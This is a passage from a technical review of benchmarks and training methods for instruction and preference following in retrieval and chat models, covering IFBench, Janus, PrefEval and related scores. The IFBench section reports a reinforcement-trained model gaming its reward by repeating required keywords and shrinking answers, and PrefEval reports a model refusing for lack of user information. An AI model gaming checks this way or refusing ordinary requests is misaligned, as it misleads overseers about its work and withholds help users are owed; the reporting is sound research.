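A single vector can therefore carry the direction of a relation, and the larger model could apply what it had learned to a relation it hadn't trained on. But its scores on the realistic set varied widely around the average, from 97.5% on who did what to whom to 17.6% on which thing contains or outranks another.

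Wu and Zhang don't report how well the tuned models handled ordinary searches, and results on NevIR suggest this matters. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a small bi-encoder on NevIR until it did best on negation, it got 50% of the pairs right, up from 11%, but its average reciprocal rank on ordinary MS MARCO queries was only 0.06. A version from the same training run, chosen to balance the two goals, scored 49% and 0.20. The negation training also didn't help this model on ExcluIR, which tests exclusions in queries. The SwitchIR model may have transferred better because it was much larger, or because all six of its relations came in the same format.

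### How often preferences depend on direction

Some real searches depend on direction. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* (2019) gives the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", for which Google used to return results about Americans travelling to Brazil. Google had just added a language model, BERT, which it expected to help with one in ten US searches in English. That figure covers every kind of improvement, so it doesn't measure how common reversals are, and neither do CSFCube and SwitchIR.

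In the visa search, the direction is part of the query. SwitchIR puts it in the instruction and leaves the query neutral, which is probably less common. SwitchIR also guarantees that a document with the reversed relation exists. The web may have no such page, and if it does, a user who sees that page ranked first may find the right one ranked second.

Most preferences in the earlier benchmarks don't reverse a relation. A children's article and a scientific paper on climate change differ in vocabulary, length and detail, so a retriever has more cues to use than it does in a Relational Flip. A low score on Relational Flips is therefore weak evidence that a retriever would fail the blogger who writes for children. The CSFCube result is closer to everyday use, since researchers often want papers that share a method or a problem. The facet instructions barely changed which papers GritLM and GPT-4o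 ranked first.

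## Janus and IFBench, which widen the instructions chat models learn from

Training retrievers on an instruction for each query made them more responsive to individual wishes. Janus applies a similar idea to chat models, which write answers instead of ranking documents. IFBench tests how well chat models follow new constraints that a program can check.

### Three sets of preferences for each request

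A system message is text that comes before the user's request and tells the model how to behave. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* that open chat models adapted poorly to new system messages. They suspected this was because developers usually train these models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

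They collected 65,653 requests from existing datasets and filtered out those that already stated a preference. GPT-4-Turbo then built the training set:

1. It wrote three different sets of preferences for each request. Each set covered style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and the avoidance of harm.
2. It turned each set into a system message about a paragraph long.
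3. It wrote an answer to the request that suited each system message.

One request is for a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. Its system message describes a mentor whose students know basic programming and want to see several solutions, so the answer gives a one-line version and a longer one.

Lee and colleagues point out that this message would suit any coding problem, so it isn't strictly a per-query instruction. But each request appears with three different right answers, which rarely happens in ordinary task-level training. Lee and colleagues tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the tuned model Janus.

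### Results on new preferences

For the test, Lee and colleagues took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks, including Self-Instruct, and attached three new system messages to each. After removing some poor examples, they had 921. GPT-4-Turbo graded each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met the stated preferences:

| Model | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.35 |
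| Janus | 4.17 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 (an earlier version) | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |

People also compared pairs of answers. They judged Janus's answer better, or both good, in 75% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% with the earlier GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often people preferred Janus.

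All of these models are now old, but the comparison between different versions of Janus is still useful. Lee and colleagues trained four versions on the same requests:

| System message in training | Answers in training | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Written for particular preferences | 4.01 |
| States the preferences | Written for those preferences | 4.17 |

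The third version learned from answers that suited particular preferences, but its training data left out the preferences themselves. It still achieved nearly half the total gain, perhaps because those answers were more detailed. Stating the preferences added the remaining 0.16 points. This gain is small, but the last two rows differ only in the system message, so it is good evidence that stating the preferences helped.

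Showing the model several preferences for the same request seems to have mattered less. A version trained with one system message per request instead of three scored within 0.05 points of Janus on all five groups of test requests.

It isn't clear how much the grades depend on following the preferences. When Lee and colleagues withheld the system messages during the test, Janus's average fell only slightly, which they interpret as a sign that Janus gives good answers with or without a message. But the grading criteria describe the preferences, so Janus should lose a lot when, like an instruction-blind ranker, it never sees them. Mistral 7B Instruct lost much more than Janus did, so the grades do reflect some differences.

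A more direct test would also grade each answer against the other two users' criteria. If Janus follows preferences, its answers should score clearly lower on those. Lee and colleagues found that Janus's three answers to a request shared less wording than Mistral's or GPT-4-Turbo's, but this doesn't show that the answers differed in the ways users had asked for.

### How closely the test resembles the training data

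GPT-4-Turbo wrote the preferences and answers that Janus learned from. It also wrote the test's preferences, grading criteria and reference answers, and graded the results. For each grade, it was given its own reference answer as an example of a score of 5. Janus may therefore have scored higher by learning to write like GPT-4-Turbo. Janus's answers were longer than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo, and about as long as the reference answers.

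Lee and colleagues checked that the test's system messages weren't copies of those in training, and found little overlap in wording, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two instructions can mean nearly the same thing without sharing any words, as "use simple vocabulary" and "avoid technical terms" do. The test preferences also cover the same four areas as the training preferences, so Janus was tested on new combinations and wordings, but not necessarily on new kinds of preference.

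Nine annotators reviewed the test before its release. They judged that 70% of GPT-4-Turbo's reference answers were good and that 24% met the request but not the preferences. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 of the 945 examples, so many of the flawed answers probably stayed in the test. The training answers came from the same model, so a similar share of them may ignore the preferences.

The human comparisons only partly avoid the problem of using GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, because the human judges used its grading criteria and reference answers. They were also judging on behalf of imaginary users.

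### Constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested only constraints that a short program can check, so they didn't need a judge. An earlier test, IFEval, has 25 types of such constraints, including word limits and required keywords. By 2025, many leading models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on it.

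IFBench, a benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 requests that people had typed into a chatbot. One constraint requires two statements for every question. Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints.

However, IFBench also uses difficult constraints, and some of the gap must come from that. For example, putting every tenth word in French would be hard for a model even if it had never trained for IFEval.

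Another of their experiments separates unfamiliarity from difficulty. They trained some models on the same constraints as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than ones trained on the test's range. Every model took the same test, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on that range alone, and often better.

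### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

A program that checks constraints can also be used to train a model to meet them. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They added constraints from the combined set to ordinary requests and had the model write 16 answers to each. During reinforcement learning, the program rewarded each answer for every constraint it met.

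This training raised the IFBench score of a version of Tülu 3 from 25.5 to 44.6. The gains varied widely by type of constraint. Scores on constraints about particular words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, but scores on counting constraints rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

Varied training generally helped. Models trained on requests with up to five or six constraints did better than models trained on requests with up to three, even though IFEval never uses more than three at once and IFBench never more than two. Adding IFEval's constraints to the 29 new ones, five types at a time, improved scores on IFEval, which tests those same constraints, but had less effect on IFBench.

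Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same requests and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, so most of its advantage was on familiar constraints.

### Meeting the constraint but not the request

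The program doesn't check whether an answer is any good. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how a flower shop should set its prices, and the answer has to include certain keywords. The trained model just repeated the keywords over and over.

To discourage this, they added a reward model that scores each answer's general quality. The table compares the two kinds of training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's.

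| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on automatic checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The quality reward restored most of what the model had lost on AlpacaEval 2, but about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The model's IFBench score rose by 16 points, but its score on AdvancedIF, where people wrote the criteria and a model judges the answers, fell by 1.8 points. The median length of its answers to a separate set of requests dropped from 114 words to 28.5. By then, some highly rewarded training answers contained only the words the constraints required.

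Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative training set, in which a model drafts a document and is rewarded mostly for its content. Training on this set avoided the very short answers and raised the score on their own benchmark from 42 to 82, but scores on two other tests, IFBench and AdvancedIF, rose by less than a point.

### From bullet points to "I dislike jargon"

"Use three bullet points" states exactly what the answer must contain, and the same program can check the answer to any request. "I dislike jargon" leaves the model to decide which words count as jargon, which depends on the reader. A consultant writing about emissions might find "carbon sink" ordinary, but an eight-year-old wouldn't. The preference also has exceptions. If someone who dislikes jargon asks what "albedo" means, the answer has to use the word.

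A preference like this also comes in degrees, so an answer can have less jargon than usual but still too much for this user. A program can't easily reward such differences, and a judge model can make mistakes that training exploits. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on Janus's data, they had to add general helpfulness data to stop it from rewarding answers that merely paraphrased the system message.

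Training on criteria that a language model judges can still work well. *VerIF* (2025) combines program checks with a language model that judges content and style. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's score by 13 points on CFBench, a test with a wide range of constraints, and by 10 points on IFEval, where a program can check every constraint. Removing the program checks lowered the IFEval score by 8 points but left the CFBench score about the same.

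For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote detailed criteria for about 900 training examples. Training Qwen3-4B on these examples raised its score on new tasks of the same kind from 57.9% to 73.4%, about equal to the score of a model roughly 60 times larger without this training. Its scores also rose on other benchmarks, by 12.4 points on the part of AdvancedIF that tests system messages and from 23.6% to 45.7% on a test of whether models keep following earlier instructions.

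Goldstein and colleagues saw much less transfer from a set of more than 34,000 generated examples. They used a different base model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a small set of carefully written criteria may teach a model more than a large set of generated ones.

### Scores of newer models

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. By November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. Models may have become better at handling new constraints, or developers may have trained them on similar ones, which is possible because IFTrain and the IFBench constraints are public.

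Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, put 54 of IFBench's constraints into conversations and tested 14 models. Seven of them also had IFBench scores, and each scored about half as high in the conversations. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. The average fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, because the models met each constraint about as often but had more chances to miss one.

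ComplexIF also has tasks with judged instructions, such as keeping to a persona or writing for a particular audience. Models met 90.6% of these individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the checkable constraints, so a constraint that is easy to check isn't necessarily easy to meet. Few users need a keyword at an exact position, and models probably get much more practice at adjusting their tone.

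The 90.6% doesn't measure how often models changed their answers to suit the user, because a model that is friendly anyway meets a request for a friendly tone without using the instruction. Scores also depended on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had three judge models grade the same answers, a tested model's score varied by 7 points on average, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

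Goldstein and colleagues tested some newer models on drafting documents. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to a named section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.65, and Kimi K3 from 0.95 to 0.84. A dislike of jargon usually applies to a whole answer, so the whole-document scores may be more relevant to personal preferences.

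### Near-identical instructions with different answers

In *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained chat models in a way that resembles training retrievers on opposite instructions.

GPT-4 split each of 1,773 instructions into its separate requirements, changed one, and put the instruction back together. For example, one instruction is to write a short, polite text asking a supervisor for time off to pick up a child. The variant changes "polite" to "casual" and keeps everything else the same, so a polite text that correctly answers the original is a wrong answer to the variant.

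GPT-4 also wrote the answers. In one version of the training set, it changed only as much of the original answer as the new instruction required, so that unrelated differences wouldn't distract the model. Yang and colleagues trained six chat models on these pairs and tested them on 680 new instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Further training | Instructions followed |
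|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| Original instructions only | 56.3% |
| Variants, right answers only | 59.3% |
| Variants, right and wrong answers | 60.4% |

Adding the variants helped more than adding the wrong answers. But the training set with variants was also several times larger, so the gain may have come partly from having more examples.

Training on the wrong answers helped the models more with recognising a suitable answer than with writing one. To test recognition, Yang and colleagues showed each model an instruction and an answer written for either that instruction or a variant of it, then asked whether the answer followed the instruction. Llama-2-7B-Chat gained 4.5 points on this task, compared with 1.2 points on writing. The other five models gained 10 to 16 points on recognition. This could help explain why training on opposite instructions works well for retrievers, which only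 have to choose between documents.

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to improve Janus. Starting with a version trained on a third of the data, they used DPO to teach it to prefer an answer that suited the system message over one written for a different user with the same request. Its average grade rose from 4.14 to 4.24, compared with 4.17 for a version trained on all the data without this contrast. The differences are small and come from the same GPT-4-Turbo judge, but they suggest that chat models also learn more about a preference when they see an answer that would suit someone else.

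## PrefEval and reworded requests in chat models

Janus and IFBench give a model its instructions along with the request. In real conversations, people often mention a preference once and expect the chatbot to take it into account later. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether chat models do this.

### A preference and a later question

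PrefEval has 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday topics, such as travel, shopping and pets. The user reveals the preference at the start of the conversation and asks the question at the end, after unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. The most obvious answer to each question would violate the preference. These questions serve the same purpose as instruction negatives in search, except that the model has to avoid writing the tempting wrong answer itself.

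In one pair, the user first mentions a severe peanut allergy and later asks which authentic Thai restaurants to try on a trip to Thailand next month. Thai cooking often uses peanuts, so an ordinary list of popular restaurants could put this user in danger. A good answer would suggest places that can cater for the allergy.

Each preference comes in three forms:

1. **Explicit.** The user states it in one sentence.
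2. **Implicit, through a choice.** The user accepts or rejects some options. For example, a user who is offered four video games picks the only one without pixel art and says that the others don't appeal.
3. **Implicit, in passing.** The user mentions it in one sentence of a four- to eight-turn conversation about something else.

The choices can be ambiguous. Someone who turns down three games with pixel art may dislike the style, or may have played them already.

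To score an answer, Claude 3 Sonnet checks whether it violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and helps the user. These checks separate four kinds of error, which might look like this for the peanut allergy:

| Error | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | A list of popular restaurants that doesn't mention peanuts |
| Invented preference | Restaurants chosen because the user is supposedly vegetarian, with peanut dishes among the suggestions |
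| Inconsistent | An answer that mentions the allergy, then recommends a place known for its peanut sauce |
| Unhelpful | A reply that recommends nothing |

An answer is correct only if it has none of these errors. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and found 5% of them wrong. Judges also agreed fairly well with people in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a later test of preference following in long conversations, where Claude Sonnet 4's overall ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.878.

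### How accuracy falls

The models answered about 80% of questions correctly when the question came soon after an explicit preference. After five turns of unrelated conversation, accuracy was below 30%, and between 30 and 300 turns it fell close to zero. The table gives the averages after 10 turns, or about 3,000 tokens. The reminder is a sentence added after the question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and respect the user's preference.

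| Model | Explicit preference | Explicit, with reminder | Mentioned in passing | In passing, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 99.0% | 7.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8% | 91.7% | 6.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 84.5% | 5.8% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 45.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 89.6% | 10.7% | 72.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2% | 93.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |

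Zhao and colleagues summarise accuracy without a reminder as below 10% for most models, but for explicit preferences only Llama 3 8B's average was that low. Some correct answers were probably luck. Accuracy was highest on questions about pets, at 21% to 42%, perhaps because a model can suggest a cat without taking the user's phobia of birds into account.

The reminder is a task-level instruction, because the same sentence suits every question in the benchmark. It doesn't repeat the preference, yet it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 13% to 99%. The model could evidently find the preference and act on it, but without the reminder it didn't treat an earlier remark as an instruction for a later question.

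Reminders and similar prompts also led models to invent preferences more often, and sometimes led Claude 3 Sonnet to refuse to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user.

Models did better when they only had to recognise a suitable answer. In a multiple-choice version with explicit preferences, they scored between 42% and 74% at the same conversation length and without a reminder. Random guessing would score 25%.

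Adding other preferences to the conversation, even unrelated or conflicting ones, made Claude 3 Sonnet more likely to follow the original one. In the test with conflicting preferences, the original came after the conflicting one, so the model only had to follow the more recent statement.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 16 of the 20 topics and tested it on the other four. Mistral had written the training answers with the reminder, but the training prompts left it out, so the model in effect learned to behave as if someone had reminded it. On the unseen topics, it did better than any of the prompting methods, including one that searched the conversation for relevant exchanges. A version trained with 10 turns between preference and question also did well with 70. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new preferences, although every question had the same basic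 design.

### Newer models and less direct preferences

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model had already outperformed them when PrefEval came out. After 10 turns without a reminder, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, got 50% of the restaurant questions right, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each got 7%. After 300 turns, o1-preview scored only 14% without a reminder but 98% with one, while GPT-4o scored 23% with one. These figures cover only one topic, but they show that the near-zero scores didn't reflect a general limit of chat models.

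Later benchmarks have mostly made the preferences harder to infer. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 users who seldom state what they like. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that reveals their eating habits. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%. They did worse when a user's preferences contradicted stereotypes about people with the user's background, so they may have been relying partly on those stereotypes.

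Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, has since beaten those scores too. Jiang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on questions of the same kind, and it reached 53%. A version that kept a short written summary of each user reached 55%. The training and test questions came from the same process, so the gain might be smaller for real users.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences that change. One simulated user likes philosophical discussion in which the assistant answers with questions. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she doesn't say so when she mentions the new job. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should give direct advice.

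The benchmark has 4,245 questions, each with five possible answers and a six-month conversation history. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers suits the old preference. All 25 models that Li and colleagues tested chose this outdated answer more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best accuracy, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

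The scores are that low partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that five models all got wrong without the history. A model that ignored the user and chose the answers those five models tend to favour would therefore score close to zero.

It's also unclear how confident a model should be that a life event has changed someone's preferences. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people before and after events they had planned, and only 17.5% of the events substantially changed several related preferences. Keeping the old preference would often be sensible unless there were other signs of a change.

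Another experiment separates inferring a preference from following it. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating how the user's preference had changed, two of the newest models gained 11 to 22 points. Giving the same models only the relevant conversations, without that sentence, didn't help. Much of the models' difficulty was therefore working out what the user now wanted.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a still newer test, combines chats with activity from other apps and bases its simulated users on more than a million anonymised social media interactions. Given full histories averaging about 400,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on questions asked after a preference had changed or expired. The task differs from PrefEval's, but models no longer seem to lose track of nearly every preference in a long history. The best overall score, 53.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, also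 covers tasks such as ranking social media posts and deciding when to send a user an alert, so it doesn't measure preference following alone.

### Ten versions of a request

A chat model should also behave consistently when a change in the request makes no difference to what the user wants. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this with IFEval's 541 prompts, whose constraints a program can check. They used GPT-5 mini to help write nine variants of each prompt, three of each kind:

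| Kind of variant | Example, from a request for a blog post on sleep of at least 400 words |
|---|---|
| Rewording | The same request in different words, still with at least 400 words |
| Added constraint | The same request, plus a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint or task | A post of around 450 words |

Their score, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes all $k$ versions of a prompt:

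$$\text{reliable@}k=\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer to version $j$ meets the constraints being checked and 0 otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all 541 groups. Robustness@10 similarly focuses on the worst result in a group, but it gives partial credit. A model can't get a high reliable@k by ignoring instructions consistently, because each answer also has to be correct.

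The last column below shows a calculated reliable@10, which assumes that a model is as accurate on every version as on the originals and that failing one version makes it no more likely to fail another.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | reliable@10 | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 18.1 |
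| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 0.4 |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models tested, but it fell by 17.5 points. Some drop is almost inevitable because a model has to pass ten times in a row. All four models scored well above the last column, so their failures tended to cluster on the same requests. Accuracy also doesn't fully determine reliability. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th for accuracy but 7th for reliable@10.

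Rewording accounts for only part of the drop. GPT-5 scored 90.4 when it had to pass the original request and three rewordings, 88.7 when the three other versions changed constraints or tasks instead, and 86.5 when they added constraints.

The variants with changed constraints test whether a model can adjust to a small change in what the user wants. They don't test steadiness in the usual sense, because a request for a post of around 450 words needs a different answer from a request for one of at least 400. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from 600 words to 610 made many answers fail.

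Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, which slightly lowered its reliability. Training it instead on variants of IFEval's prompts raised its reliability steadily as they added more variants, to above 45%. They removed exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, but the remaining variants were still closely related to the test prompts, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of request.

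### Constraints that should change nothing

An added constraint can also affect the quality of the answer itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with SUSTAINSCORE. They first had a model solve a set of problems and kept the ones it got right. From each correct answer, they extracted five constraints that the answer already met, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. If the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, for instance, one constraint might be to use that method. The model then tried the same problems again with the constraints added:

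$$\text{SUSTAINSCORE}=100\times\frac{\text{problems solved both without and with the constraints}}{\text{problems solved without them}}.$$

| Model | Maths | Questions needing several facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

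GPT-4.1 mini failed nearly half of the coding problems it had previously solved, even though it met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval. Sometimes the constraints led models into faulty reasoning. In other cases, a model found the right solution but gave it in the wrong form or left part of it out. Code may suffer most because a small departure from the required form can stop a program from running.

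Part of the loss comes from something other than the constraints. A model may fail a problem it solved before, so testing it only on problems it has solved makes a decline likely. To check this, Qi and colleagues rewrote maths problems to be as long as the constrained versions, but without constraints, and gave them to six models. The models solved 93% to 98% of these, compared with 87% to 91% of the constrained ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the longer wording alone accounted for about 7 of the 10 points it lost. The constraints themselves lowered scores by only about 3 to 8 points in this test.

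The constraints may also be harder than they look, because writing exactly 137 words on purpose takes planning, even though an answer can happen to have that length. SUSTAINSCORE doesn't check whether the second answer meets the constraints, so a model could score well by ignoring them and focusing on the problem.

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models on instructions that apply only under certain conditions. Models answered multiple-choice questions and then had to change the answer in some simple way, such as adding one if it was a number and leaving it alone otherwise. If the correct answer to a maths question was "none of these", the model was supposed to print it unchanged.

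Instructions that should have had no effect still lowered performance by a further 5% to 30%. The models were from the time of GPT-4o, so the size of the drop is out of date. But the test isolates the ability to recognise when an instruction doesn't apply, which models also need when following personal preferences.

### Preferences where they don't belong

PrefEval can't show whether a model uses a preference only when it is relevant, because every question in it calls for the preference. A model that mentioned a user's peanut allergy in every answer might do well on the restaurant questions, but it would be tiresome in conversations about other subjects.

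*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of such over-application. A user who generally prefers convenience to low prices asks whether DHL delivers to homes in Hoi An, Vietnam. The bad answer says that it does, then adds that the package stays in DHL's custody the entire way. The user asked a factual question, and the answer includes this reassurance only because of the stored preference.

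Several benchmarks now test for this. *OP-Bench* (2026) scores assistants that have memory on whether their answers are irrelevant, flattering or repetitive. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a user profile along with maths and general knowledge questions whose answers don't depend on the user. It measures whether details from the profile appear in the answers and whether accuracy falls. The profile therefore has much the same role as the constraints in SUSTAINSCORE.

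PersonaMem-v3 measures both sides of the problem. Some of its questions call for a personalised answer, while others are general questions that the model should answer without bringing up the user's preferences. The table compares several ways of giving a model the same history:

| Model | Access to the history | Personalised answers | Restraint on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All of it | 46.6 | 85.2 |
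| GPT-5.5 | Written summary | 57.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All of it | 45.3 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written summary | 52.5 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Searches the files | 48.9 | 87.3 |

GPT-5.5 gained 11 points on personalised answers but lost 7 on restraint when it was given a summary instead of the full history. Jiang and colleagues call this loss an "over-personalization tax". Because a summary consists mostly of facts about the user, those facts may seem relevant to every question.

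The loss isn't inevitable, because Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on both measures when it used a summary. Its score for keeping sensitive events out of its answers also rose from 38.0 to 60.2, and its score for respecting requests not to personalise rose from 59.7 to 70.7. GPT-5.5 got slightly worse on these last two.

A model that never personalises its answers can easily score well for restraint on general questions, so that score is only meaningful alongside the score for personalised answers. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most restraint on general questions but gave a suitable personalised answer only about half the time.

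A preference can also be relevant but add little. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), a user profile helps most when the right answer depends on the user and the conversation hasn't yet revealed what they want. Most of the assistants tested gave shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened their answers more tended to get lower preference ratings. Someone who likes short explanations may still need a long one for some questions, so making every answer brief applies the preference even where it doesn't suit the question.

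## How the scores differ on the same behaviour

The same retriever can appear to follow instructions by one score and ignore them by another. Some of these disagreements arise because the benchmarks use different queries, documents and kinds of instruction. Others come from the scoring formulas, and these are easiest to see in a small example where we know exactly what each ranker did.

### Three rankers and one query

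Take the earlier example of the blogger and the consultant who both search for the causes of climate change. The right document is a children's article for the blogger and a scientific paper for the consultant. Three rankers return these lists:

| Ranker | List for the blogger | List for the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-blind | Article, paper | Article, paper |
| Obedient | Article, paper | Paper, article |
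| Disrupted | Article, paper | Page about armadillos, article, paper |

The disrupted ranker reacts to the consultant's instruction, but only by putting an unrelated page first. These are the scores, calculated from the formulas on a scale where 1 is the best possible:

| Score | Instruction-blind | Obedient | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nDCG@10 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Robustness@10 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.50 |
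| p-MRR for the article, from blogger to consultant | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| p-MRR for both documents, each in its own direction | 0 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| SICR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 0 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| FlipBoth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

SICR and WISE also need a ranking for the query alone. In the table, this ranking is assumed to be the same for all three rankers, with the article first and the paper second, and each person's instruction is treated as the reverse of the other's.

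FollowIR's version of p-MRR gives the obedient ranker and the disrupted one the same score, because it scores only the document that stops being relevant, and both rankers move the article from first to second. Scoring the paper as well shows the difference. The paper should fall when the request changes from the consultant's to the blogger's, but the disrupted ranker moves it up from third to second, for a score of −0.33. CSFCube's version of p-MRR tests changes in both directions.

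The disrupted ranker scores lower on Robustness than the instruction-blind one. This is reasonable from the consultant's point of view, because the paper has dropped to third. But a low Robustness score could come from either ignoring an instruction or reacting to it badly.

The obedient ranker gets no credit under SICR because the article was already first and couldn't rise, and the paper was already last and couldn't fall. It gets half marks under WISE because the paper couldn't fall. In a longer list, the paper would have room to fall, but the article still couldn't rise.

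According to *Every Clause Counts*, WISE and SICR reward a model only when its ranking moves in the direction the instruction specifies. One document can move in that direction even if the list as a whole does not. The disrupted ranker scores 0.33 on WISE because the article fell when the consultant didn't want it, and the formula doesn't account for what took its place.

FlipBoth separates the obedient ranker from the other two, but it depends only on the order of the article and the paper. The obedient ranker would still get a perfect score if it placed 50 irrelevant pages above both.

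INSTFOL, IFIR's score based on a judge model's ratings, has the opposite weakness because Song and colleagues average the ratings of the top 20 passages without weighting them by rank. All three documents in this example fit within the top 20, so swapping the article and the paper would leave INSTFOL at 0.

### The same disagreements among real models

E5-Mistral scores higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct on InstructIR (Robustness of 55.4 versus 35.3) but lower on FollowIR (p-MRR of −3.5 versus +10.1). The rankings differ because the benchmarks measure different things. E5-Mistral's search training helps it find a passage that resembles a user's description, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has no such training, responds better to added conditions.

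NV-Embed-v2, another example, did best on four of the seven datasets in Velev's tests and averaged an nDCG of 92.8 on InstructIR, far above what a ranker that ignores instructions could reach. Yet its p-MRR on FollowIR was −0.4. In their work on mFollowIR, Weller and colleagues explain that a model with a high nDCG can have a low p-MRR because it may not need the instruction to find the relevant documents, or may pick out useful keywords from the instruction without understanding the rest of it.

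The scores also disagree in Weller and colleagues' training experiments on Promptriever, which kept the benchmarks constant. Training with instruction negatives raised p-MRR but not Robustness, and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 lowered Robustness sharply but hardly affected p-MRR.

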